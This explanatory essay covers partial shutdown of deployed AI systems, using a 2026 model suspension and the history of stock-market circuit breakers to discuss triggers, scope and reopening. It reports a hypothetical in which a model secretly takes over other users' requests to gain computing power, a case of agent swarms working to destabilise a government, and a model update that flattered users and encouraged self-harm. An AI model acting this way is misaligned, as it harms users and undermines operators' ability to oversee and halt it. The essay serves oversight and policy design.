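# Graduated shutdown of deployed AI systems: partial halts by capability, user group and domain, and what stock-market halts teach about them

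## What it means to shut an AI system down in part

A graduated shutdown is a prepared series of restrictions, from mild to total, on an AI system already in public use. The operator can apply each restriction alone and lift it later. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to immediately cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide.

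A total shutdown stops a deployed model for every user and every use. A partial halt is any step short of that, such as removing one capability or one group of users while leaving the rest of the service up. The government's June order called for a partial halt, since it named one group of users, but the result was a total shutdown of two models. Access to Anthropic's other models continued, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no means of carrying out the partial halt because of the route a model takes from the company that trains it to the person who types a question.

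### How a hosted model reaches its users

A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or by a cloud company working with the developer. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) stay on the servers.

People can reach the same model through several routes. Fable 5 was available through Anthropic's own chat and coding products, a direct connection for programmers, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These routes reopened at different times. On 30 June, Anthropic said access would return to its own products the next day and to the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

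Many of these connections come from other companies that have built applications on top of the model. These companies send inputs and receive outputs, often without any view of the model's inner workings (*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, 2026). The developer, in turn, can see the application's account but not necessarily the people using the application. In *Deployment corrections*, an early and detailed plan for restricting models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) noted that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily but needs identity checks and data-sharing agreements to reach those customers' own customers. Much of the traffic also comes from software rather than people. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that customer checks designed for a few large computing jobs are poorly suited to large numbers of small, automatically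 generated requests.

A single firm can also have several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, provides models to other businesses and operates its own chatbot. A halt that is simple in the chatbot, where each user has an account, may be much harder where the firm sells to other businesses.

Agents add a further layer because they join a model to a program that can act, for example by sending emails, running code or placing orders. The model only produces a request to send an email. The program holds the password to the mail account and sends the email. The legal scholar Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), lists six places where someone could halt a running agent, none of which stops everything.

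| Where the halt applies | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company deploying the agent | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deploying company or cloud operator | The model, for all its other users; the program, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
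| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with its pending actions |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already sold, since export controls govern purchase and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the machine; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

No halt at any of these points recalls a message already sent or reverses a payment already made. But the program is ordinary software, and the usual measures work on it. Revoking a password or closing an account stops the agent from using that account, whatever text the model produces afterward.

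An operator can halt part of an AI system only if some layer lets it identify which users or requests to stop. It can see, for example, that an account belongs to a particular company or that a request mentions malware. In June, Anthropic had to distinguish people by citizenship, which none of its layers reliably recorded.

### Why open-weight models are out of reach

Partial shutdown assumes that the model stays on a host's server. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and they lose all these powers over downloaded copies.

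Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they estimate is downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can ship filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. The developer also cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse back to its source, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

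Websites that distribute open-weight models can still take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also restrict its own customers. But those customers can move to another host or run a copy themselves, so the developer cannot halt the model's use.

### Five ways to halt a system in part

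A partial halt can limit an AI system by capability, user group, domain of use, place or rate. O'Brien and colleagues included most of these in their 2023 list of "deployment corrections", with shutdown as the last resort.

A capability halt removes something the model can do. When Fable 5 came back in July, a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs, blocked certain cybersecurity tasks and passed those requests to a fallback model, the older and weaker Opus 4.8. A halt by user group restricts which people or organisations can use the model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned in late June for selected US organisations while others waited. A halt by domain bars use of the model in a particular field, as when a developer forbids its use in self-driving cars but still allows it for office work. A halt by place blocks access in a particular location,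 as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. A rate halt limits how much customers can use the model, for example by capping the number of prompts they can submit in an hour.

Capability and domain are easy to confuse. A classifier works from the request, and a hospital and a games studio may send the same request for a piece of code. To restrict only the hospital's use, the developer has to know who the customer is and what the answer is for, so O'Brien and colleagues tie such restrictions to customer checks. Similarly, an internet address gives a user's rough location but not their nationality. The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign addresses would not have satisfied it.

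Limiting the rate of use is the bluntest of the five. A cap weakens a model across many fields at once, whereas a classifier can target one dangerous skill. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) draws this contrast in discussing access for cyber defenders. A cap is useful when nobody yet knows which requests are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts and then discovers that the higher limit has made swarms of agents practical, some of them working to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers it has listed in advance as critical to safety, such as emergency services. This combines a rate halt with an exemption by user group, and most realistic halts would probably be similar mixtures.

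### Trigger, scope, duration and reopening

Designing a halt means settling four things. The trigger is the measured condition or decision that starts the halt. The scope is what stops, and for whom. The duration is how long the halt lasts. Reopening covers the conditions and steps for resuming service.

Another invented case in *Deployment corrections* uses all four. In the middle of the night, a language model begins giving answers unrelated to what users asked. The share of responses that customers mark as unsatisfactory passes a preset limit of 3 percent, and the system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. Those users still get strange answers about 15 percent of the time. By five in the morning, the security team has concluded that somebody is hijacking requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and orders a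 full shutdown. The company then learns that the model itself had been taking over other users' requests to get more computing power. It keeps the model offline and will not replace it with an older one until it knows whether the older models could do the same.

The halt in the story needed two triggers, one automatic and one human. The automatic limit took effect within hours, in response to a symptom nobody understood, but a person had to recognize that the initial scope was too narrow. The halt had no set end date because the company did not know when it would get the answer it was waiting for.

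A halt can instead end after a fixed time. Perez proposes that a government order to interrupt an AI system should lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. A fixed term protects users from a halt that continues through neglect, but it may expire before anyone has repaired the fault. Lawmakers have given the least attention to reopening. In a survey of forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

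### Stopping too little and stopping too much

A halt can fail by stopping too much or by stopping too little, which includes stopping too late or never. Perez illustrates both with the red button on an escalator. Washington's transit authority long avoided drawing attention to its buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. This made it more likely that nobody would stop an escalator in an emergency. The authority put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

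Every safety classifier involves the same trade-off. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99 percent of the dangerous requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic openly accepted this trade-off with Fable 5, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. The classifier it added before the July reopening stopped over 99 percent of attempts to use the bypass that had alarmed the government, but it also interrupted routine coding more often.

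Halting too little and halting too much harm different people. A halt that stops too little mostly harms outsiders, such as the owner of a computer that an attacker breaks into with the model's help. A halt that stops too much takes a tool away from users, the businesses that built on it, and the people those businesses serve. The developer loses revenue and may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Because the developer feels the effects of an unnecessary halt immediately and in full, but only part of the damage from a missing one, it would probably halt too rarely if left to itself. An official who would be blamed for an attack but not for an outage would be tempted to halt too often.

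There is more evidence on missed halts than on needless ones. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. That suggests missed halts are common. But a database of harms is unlikely to include harms that a timely stop prevented, or needless stops that only made people lose a week's work, so we can't tell from this figure which error is more common.

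If the mildest step disrupts little, an operator can take it on weak evidence and keep total shutdown for strong evidence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a scale of this kind, with a low threshold for filtering outputs and a high one for withdrawing the model. But a partial halt is worth having only if the danger stays inside the part that has stopped. In one of their cases, attackers have learned to defeat a model's filters, and the company considers keeping the service open only for trusted customers. It decides against this because the attackers could break into the trusted accounts.

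### Why stock markets, and how to measure a halt

Partial shutdowns have had little real testing on AI systems. Stock exchanges have much more experience with halts. Since 1988 they have had market circuit breakers, rules that pause trading when prices fall by a set amount, with longer pauses for deeper falls. The rules fix the trigger, scope and duration in advance. Exchanges in several countries have used them repeatedly, and researchers can use price and trade records to examine what happened before and after each pause. But a trading halt stops people from dealing with one another, usually for minutes or hours, while an AI halt takes away a tool they may need for their work. The question that carries over best to AI is how people behave when they know a halt may be coming.

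Even with good records, the effect of a halt is hard to isolate. Exchanges stop trading on bad days, so a researcher who compared halted days with ordinary ones would mistake the effects of the panic for effects of the halt it triggered. The best way to avoid this would be to impose halts at random, but no exchange or AI company is likely to do that to its customers on a large scale.

Researchers look instead for a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. If a regulator suddenly blocks a chatbot in one country, programmers there lose it for reasons unrelated to how well they were working at the time. Comparing their output before and after the ban can then give researchers some idea of how much the chatbot helped them, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

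Since something else usually does change, many studies add a second comparison, called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the affected group and subtract the change in an unaffected group over the same period:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose programmers in the country with the ban go from 50 finished tasks a week to 44, while those in a neighbouring country go from 50 to 48 because both countries had a public holiday. The estimated effect of the ban is −6 − (−2) = −4, or four fewer tasks a week. This method assumes that without the ban, output would have changed by the same amount in both groups, and researchers usually check whether it did so in earlier weeks. Evasion can also bias the estimate. Programmers who get around the block are counted as cut off even though they still use the chatbot, so the estimate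 understates how much the ban reduced the output of those who obeyed it.

The scope of a halt also determines how much anyone can learn from it. A ban in one country leaves users elsewhere as a comparison group. The suspension of 12 June applied to every user of Fable 5 on the same day, so there was no one to compare them with.

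## How stock markets came to halt trading in stages

American exchanges first agreed to halt trading together after the crash of October 1987. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. By the middle of Tuesday, sellers so outnumbered buyers that trading had stopped in many stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which guarantee that each side of a trade gets what it is owed, had failed. Prices recovered that afternoon. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, later described the episode as a near shutdown of the markets.

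The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, concluded that the breakdowns of October 1987 had worked as unplanned halts. It urged the exchanges to design coordinated halts in advance, so that they would not depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". If a bad enough panic will stop trading anyway, a halt that everyone knows about and that begins everywhere at once should do less damage than a scattered one, whether or not it calms anyone.

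In May 1988, a panel of federal financial regulators proposed that all US trading in stocks, options and stock-index futures stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400 (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). The panel's chairman warned in testimony the next month that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would be "self-defeating" (Gould, 1988). The exchanges adopted the two steps that October.

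### Fixed triggers and the halt of 1997

In 1988, the triggers of 250 and 400 points equaled 12 and 19 percent of the Dow. The Working Group had expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12 and 20 percent, but the exchanges did not change them for more than eight years while stock prices rose. By July 1996 the same point falls were only 4.5 and 7 percent of the Dow, so the rule had become more than twice as sensitive. That month the exchanges halved the length of the halts because better technology let them handle imbalances between buy and sell orders faster. In early 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

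The first halt came on 27 October 1997, as financial turmoil in Asia worried American investors. At 2:36 pm the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. The market had fallen that far in a day 11 times since 1945, and SEC staff found little sign that it was close to breaking down. Most of the trading firms they interviewed had simply waited for the halt to end. Half the stocks in the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, were trading again within two minutes of the reopening, compared with six minutes at the ordinary opening four days earlier.

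The Dow then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. The 550-point trigger required a one-hour halt, but it was 3:30 and the market closed at 4:00, so trading ended for the day. SEC staff thought traders may have sold faster because they feared being shut out. They also said that firms using options and futures to offset their risks could have suffered severe losses if many of those contracts had expired that day. The Dow finished down 7.2 percent, which regulators agreed was too small a fall to justify closing the market. It rose 4.7 percent the next day.

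In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which the New York Stock Exchange converted into points each quarter using the Dow's average close over the previous month. The length of a halt now depended on the time of day, to leave room for a normal close. A 10 percent fall before 2:00 pm stopped trading for an hour, one between 2:00 and 2:30 stopped it for half an hour, and a later one did not stop it. A 20 percent fall stopped trading for two hours if it came before 1:00, for one hour if it came between 1:00 and 2:00, and for the rest of the day if it came later. A 30 percent fall at any time closed the market for the day.

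### The flash crash and limits on single stocks

On 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and rebounded within minutes, without triggering a market-wide halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) notes that the fall never reached the 10 percent trigger. It also began two minutes after the 2:30 cut-off, so even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading. The exchanges had raised the triggers and added the cut-off to prevent another needless halt like the one in 1997.

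An index was also poorly suited to detecting sharp falls in individual stocks. Most securities fell by less than 10 percent, but about 14 percent fell further, some to a single cent. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose price moved sharply within five minutes. The pauses covered the S&P 500 stocks at first and nearly all listed stocks a year later. However, a mistaken trade could set off a pause, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*.

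Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced these pauses in 2013, is meant to prevent the bad trade itself. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a New York Stock Exchange study, describes the mechanism. A central data processor takes each stock's average price over the last five minutes and sets a band around it. For a large stock priced above $3, the band was 5 percent either way for most of the day, so a stock averaging $100 could trade only between $95 and $105. When the lowest offer to sell that stock falls to $95, the stock enters a "limit state". If all the shares offered at that price are bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a pause of at least five minutes on every exchange.

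The SEC approved this mechanism on 31 May 2012, together with a new market-wide rule. Under that rule, a fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The exchanges measure the fall in the S&P 500, which covers more of the market than the Dow and matches the most widely traded index futures. They recalculate the trigger levels every day. Each of the first two halts can occur only once a day, and only before 3:25 pm.

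### How a reopening auction works

After a halt, the exchange that lists a stock normally reopens it with an auction. In ordinary trading, each new order is matched with the best price available, so a burst of selling fills the highest bids first, then lower ones, and the price falls. During a halt, the exchange collects orders without executing them. It then executes all the trades at the single price at which the most shares can change hands.

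Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at any price. Buyers want 400 shares at up to $96, another 400 at up to $95 and another 400 at up to $94. At $96 only 400 shares could trade, at $95 only 800, and at $94 all 1,000, so the auction price would be $94. While it collects orders, the exchange publishes the likely price and the imbalance between buyers and sellers. An investor who thinks the stock is worth $96 can see that $94 is a bargain and bid $96 for 600 shares. There are then buyers for all 1,000 shares at $96, so the stock reopens at $96 instead of $94.

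Many exchanges also set a collar, the range within which the auction must set the price. If buyers inside the collar can't absorb all the selling, the exchange can reopen with sell orders left over, or extend the halt and widen the collar. Leftover orders may push the stock straight into another halt. One trader told Wilson and colleagues, "What we need is not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". Such a halt would end when enough buyers had arrived, but nobody could say in advance when that would be.

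### The mass of small halts on 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had worked well for trouble in single stocks. On Monday 24 August 2015, after foreign markets fell steeply overnight, the exchanges had to apply it to much of the market at once. They paused trading 1,278 times, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of those pauses, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of assets and whose shares trade like a stock. On one exchange, 79 of these products were each paused five or more times.

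A fund's price depends on the prices of the stocks it holds. With many of those stocks paused or not yet open, trading firms had trouble working out what a fund was worth or offsetting the risk of buying it. Many firms traded less, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The falls set off more pauses, which made pricing even harder. Wilson and colleagues give several other reasons why firms held back, including fear that a market-wide halt would leave them unable to sell what they had just bought.

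The bands also hindered the recovery. For the first 15 minutes of trading they were twice as wide as usual, so a stock could fall from $100 to $90 before reaching its lower limit. At 9:45 they narrowed to 5 percent, and a stock with an average price of $90 would reach its upper limit at $94.50 as it recovered. Rising prices triggered more than 60 percent of the day's pauses, and 88 percent of those came after the bands had narrowed. The exchanges dropped the double-width bands for some securities in February 2020.

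Meanwhile the market-wide halt never started. In *Statement of Frank Hatheway* (2016), Nasdaq's then chief economist told an SEC advisory committee that it might have started if the exchanges had followed the price of S&P 500 futures, or a value calculated from trading on all exchanges. By 9:40 only 54 percent of the stocks on the New York Stock Exchange had opened, and an index can lag badly when many of its members aren't trading. The delays and pauses may therefore have kept the index from showing the full fall that the market-wide halt was designed to respond to. Many narrow halts can't be treated as a milder broad halt, because whatever stays open may depend on what has stopped.

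### China's 5 and 7 percent rule

In December 2015, after a stock market crash that summer, China's exchanges announced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index moved 5 percent up or down from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading would stop for the rest of the day. The exchanges said that a 7 percent move usually meant extreme volatility and a possible threat to the whole market, according to IR Impact's *Chinese exchanges to implement trading ‘circuit breaker’* (2015). After 2:45 pm, a 5 percent move would also end trading for the day, as Reuters' *China to launch stock index circuit breakers on Jan. 1* (2015) reported.

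The rule did include a planned reopening. HKEX's *New Circuit Breaker to Apply to Stock Connect's Northbound Trading* (2015), a notice from the Hong Kong exchange to investors who trade in Shanghai, describes the procedure. Unfilled orders stayed in place during the 15-minute halt, traders could add or cancel orders, and an auction restarted trading.

The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. The index triggered the first step on 4 January, when trading stopped from 1:12 to 1:27 pm, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). On 7 January it triggered both steps within half an hour of the opening. Shanghai opened at 9:30 am, and by 9:42 the index was down 5 percent. HKEX announced a halt until 9:57. At 9:58, with the index down 7 percent after about 13 minutes of trading in all, HKEX announced that trading was over for the day.

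If the index had closed at 100 the day before, trading paused at 95 and stopped for the day at 93. Anyone still holding shares when trading resumed knew that a further fall of 2.1 percent would prevent them from selling until the next morning. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2016) suspended the rule from 8 January, with the regulator's approval, one week after it had taken effect.

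### The American rule in March 2020

US exchanges next halted the whole market in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The central data processor compares the S&P 500 with its previous close every second from 9:30 each morning. When the fall reaches 7 percent, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each exchange issues a halt notice for every stock it lists. This happened at 9:34:13 am on 9 March, 9:35:44 am on 12 March, 9:30:01 am on 16 March and 12:56:17 pm on 18 March. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

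The index fell further after all four halts. Its lowest points on those days were between 8.0 and 12.2 percent below the previous close, so it never reached the second step at 13 percent. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee had proposed moving the first step back to 10 percent, partly because of reports from China that investors had rushed to sell as the market neared the limit. The MWCB Working Group studied the four days in March and recommended keeping 7 percent, though its members were exchanges and trading firms reviewing their own system. The SEC made the rule permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (March 2022).

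| Rule | Trigger and reference price | Length | Scope | Reopening | What changed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1988 | Dow 250 or 400 points below previous close | 1 hour; 2 hours | All US stocks, options and index futures | Shortened procedure late in the day | Shorter halts in 1996; higher triggers in 1997, because rising prices had made fixed points too sensitive |
| US, 1997 | Dow 350 or 550 points below previous close | 30 minutes; 1 hour | Same | Stock by stock, with advance price indications where orders were lopsided | Percentages in 1998, after a 7 percent fall closed the market early |
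| US, 1998 | One-day falls of 10, 20 or 30 percent in the Dow; points reset quarterly | 30 minutes to rest of day, depending on the hour | Same | Same day if time allowed | Lower triggers and a later cut-off in 2012, because the 2010 crash caused no halt |
| US single-stock pauses, 2010 | Sharp move within five minutes | 5 minutes | One stock | After the pause | Price bands from 2013, because mistaken trades could start a pause |
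| Limit Up-Limit Down, 2013 | 15 seconds at the edge of a band around the five-minute average price | At least 5 minutes | One stock or fund | Auction on the listing exchange | Changes to bands and auctions after the 1,278 pauses of August 2015 |
| US market-wide rule, 2012 | S&P 500 7, 13 or 20 percent below previous close | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of day | All US stocks and stock options, with matching halts in index futures | Auction on the listing exchange | Closer alignment with futures in October 2020; permanent from 2022 |
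| China, 2016 | CSI 300 5 or 7 percent above or below previous close | 15 minutes; rest of day | Stocks and index futures | Auction after the first step; next day after the second | Dropped after one week, following halts on two days |

### Lessons for designing a halt

The case for relative triggers is the clearest, because a fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as the thing it measures grows. An AI developer that set its trigger at 1,000 flagged requests a day would repeat the mistake of 1988 as its traffic increased, while a trigger set as a share of requests would adjust for that growth. But a percentage also needs a sound base. In August 2015, if a stock had not yet traded, Limit Up-Limit Down used the midpoint of the opening quotes as its first reference price, and that midpoint could be far from any sensible price. The exchanges calculated that using the previous day's close instead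 would remove 80 to 90 percent of the spurious halts.

Spacing is best measured from the price at which trading resumes.

further fall to the next step = (second trigger − first trigger) ÷ (100 − first trigger)

After a first halt at 7 percent, US stocks must fall about another 6.5 percent (6 ÷ 93) to reach the second trigger at 13 percent. In China the further fall needed was only 2.1 percent. In the US on 27 October 1997 it was 2.7 percent, because the two triggers then stood at 4.5 and 7.1 percent of the Dow. China had adopted almost the same steps that US exchanges abandoned in 1998. The second trigger was reached after 24 minutes of trading in the US in 1997 and after about a minute in China on 7 January 2016. US stocks never reached it in March 2020, when the gap between triggers was wider.

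We can't tell from only six days whether the width of the gap or the severity of the next step mattered more, especially since the rules differed in both. In 1997 and in China, the second step ended trading for the day, whereas the second American step is now another 15-minute pause. A cautious designer would leave a wide gap after the first halt and save the total stop for a much larger fall.

Exchanges still did not fully coordinate their halts in March 2020, after three decades of practice. The Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, after traders had exchanged some 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. The futures exchange also had a 5 percent overnight limit, so before three of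 the four halts its main contract was already stuck at the limit when the stock market opened. In October 2020 it widened the limit to 7 percent and began reopening futures five minutes before stocks, to give traders a price to work from. A hosted AI model that customers can reach through several cloud platforms would need similar arrangements, or users could keep using it through whichever platform halted access last.

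Exchanges can coordinate halts without using identical procedures. Hatheway wanted equity and futures exchanges to use the same measure of the market but opposed requiring every exchange to reopen in the same way, since they list very different securities. Some differences do seem to have mattered in March 2020, when funds were less likely to enter a new pause soon after reopening if their exchange automatically extended an unbalanced auction. Nasdaq did not do this at the time but has since adopted the practice. The comparison is only suggestive, because different exchanges list different funds.

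The exchanges rehearsed reopening after a total stop less than any other step. In June 2019, more than thirty years after the first market-wide rule, they first tested how they would open on the day after a 20 percent fall. While preparing, they discovered that they had planned to open in different ways. In March 2020, the month of the four halts, they agreed to use their standard opening procedures, and they tested them successfully that September. Under the permanent rule, the SEC requires exchanges to take part in every industry-wide test and to submit a joint analysis after any market-wide halt.

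## What economic theory predicts when people expect a halt

Economic models reach different conclusions about trading halts largely because they assume different kinds of market. The economist Laura Kodres observes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that models of a smoothly working market mostly imply that any stoppage is harmful, while models in which traders have unequal information are more favourable to halts. The models also focus on different periods. The case for halts rests mainly on what happens during the pause, and the case against on what people do beforehand, so both can be true of the same halt.

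### How a pause can bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, built two models in which a crash results from how orders reach the market. They assume that traders commit to orders without knowing everything that will determine the right price. A market order trades at once at whatever price is available, so the buyer doesn't know what she will pay. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, but that price doesn't adjust to events. Someone who bids $95 for a share may get it only because worse news has arrived, in which case she will have paid too much.

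These risks are small on a quiet day but large during a sudden wave of selling. The price drops quickly, and people who would buy at the new price can't tell what price they will get or how many other buyers remain. Some withdraw, so each further sale moves the price more, which makes the remaining buyers even less certain. A pause breaks this cycle by letting orders build up until they can all trade at one price, as in a reopening auction. Greenwald and Stein predict that a properly designed halt can help a market absorb a very large volume of selling.

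Falling prices also lead brokers to demand more cash from investors who have borrowed to buy shares. If an investor can't pay in time, her broker may sell her shares, which pushes the price down further. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, Subrahmanyam says a halt gives her time to find the money. He is otherwise sceptical of halts, and cites the economist Eugene Fama's objection that if shares really are worth less, stopping trade only delays the fall.

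A price limit is milder than a halt because it lets trading continue, though not beyond a set price. Kodres and O'Brien (1994) showed that such limits can sometimes leave some traders better off and none worse off. According to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), their argument concerns people who can't watch the market all the time. Such a trader may decide to sell at one price and find that the price has moved a long way before her order goes through. A limit caps that unexpected movement, so it works like insurance. The benefit depends on enough traders needing this protection, because a limit takes some chances to trade away from those who do watch constantly.

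Greenwald and Stein knew that people might react before a pause began, and they noted the criticism that the mere existence of a halt rule could make large falls self-reinforcing, as Du, Liu and Rhee (2005) recount in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*. Greenwald and Stein's model doesn't separate traders who respond early from those who respond late, so it can't show how serious that problem is.

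### Why people sell before a halt

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) presents a model that centres on early selling. Some traders need to trade for reasons unrelated to news about the shares, and they have two periods in which to do it. Without a halt rule, they split their trades between the two, according to the summary in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. With a halt rule, the market may be closed in the second period, so they move more of their trading into the first as the price nears the trigger. This makes the price swing more and a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the trigger seems to pull the price towards it.

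A simple example with illustrative numbers shows the reasoning. A trader who sells everything now gets $1 less per share than if she spread her sales through the day. If a halt catches her before she has sold, the lockout costs her $5 a share. Let *p* be the chance of a halt before she finishes. Waiting costs her 5*p* on average, so she should sell now if

5*p* > 1, which means *p* > 1/5.

More generally, she sells early when the chance of a halt exceeds the cost of selling early divided by the cost of a lockout.

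Now suppose ten such traders hold the stock. The chance of a halt is 15 percent if none of them sells early. Each early sale pushes the price closer to the trigger and raises that chance by 2 percentage points. Each trader's best choice then depends on what she expects the other nine to do.

| Others who sell early | Chance of a halt if she waits | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
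| 0 | 15% | $0.75 | Wait |
| 2 | 19% | $0.95 | Wait |
| 3 | 21% | $1.05 | Sell now |
| 9 | 33% | $1.65 | Sell now |

If all ten traders expect calm, they all wait, and the chance of a halt stays at 15 percent. If each expects at least three others to sell, they all sell, and the chance rises to 35 percent. The shares are worth the same in both cases, and each trader acts sensibly given what she expects. A little bad news can rule out the outcome in which everyone waits. If it raises the starting chance of a halt from 15 to 21 percent, selling becomes cheaper than waiting even for a trader who expects everyone else to wait. All ten then sell, and the chance reaches 41 percent.

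The same logic drives a bank run, in which depositors withdraw money because they expect others to. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) study market falls of this kind in *Circuit breakers and market runs*. Halts are the standard tool against such runs, but a badly chosen halt threshold can start one.

A rush to sell may also slow itself down, because early sales use up the best bids. If selling now came to cost $2 instead of $1, a trader would sell only when the chance of a halt passed 40 percent, so at 33 percent she would wait. Reducing the cost of the lockout has a similar effect. If a short pause cost her only $2, and selling now still cost $1, she would sell early only when the chance of a halt passed 50 percent, and these ten traders could never raise it that high. This is a reason to suspect that traders in 1997 and in China in 2016 sold partly because a halt would close the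 market for the day, and not just because the gap between triggers was narrow.

A regulator can reduce the harm further by never stopping trade completely. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal by the economist Ananth Madhavan to switch a troubled market to periodic auctions. Traders would have to wait for the next auction, but they would know that one was coming, and the price from each auction would help them judge the next. Rate limits on an AI model could work in much the same way.

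Fear of a halt can also make people trade less. In a 1997 paper, Subrahmanyam argued that well-informed traders may place smaller orders because a large one could set off the halt. Dealers then have more reason to suspect that small orders come from people who know more than they do, so they offer worse prices on them. Ordinary investors, who mostly place small orders, bear the cost even on days without a halt.

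### A rush in a market with nothing wrong

Subrahmanyam's traders have to trade for outside reasons. In an early version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) asked what a halt rule would do in a market with no flaws and no forced sellers. Their model covers one day and one stock with an uncertain final payout. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast that payout is growing. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and everyone can adjust their holdings at any moment. Without a halt rule, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, closer to the richer group's.

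Suppose the market closes for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5 percent. An optimist with $100 of her own money has borrowed $50 and holds $150 of shares. After the market closes she can't sell, however bad the news, and might end the day unable to repay, so she has to sell $50 of shares before it closes. With no one willing to borrow, the price must fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their own wealth into shares. The price at the moment of closure therefore equals the pessimists' valuation, however little of the total wealth they own. Optimists who foresee this sell earlier, which lowers the price before it reaches the trigger.

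In the main example, the optimists are right about growth and own 90 percent of the wealth, while the pessimists expect the payout to grow 2 percentage points less over the day. A quarter of the way through the day, the halt rule lowers the price by up to 1.2 percent. Daily volatility, a measure of how much the price moves, reaches 6 percent at the trigger, almost twice its level without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through, the rule's effect on the price is at most 0.3 percent and volatility peaks at 4.5 percent. By then, a closure would be shorter and the two groups' valuations are closer together.

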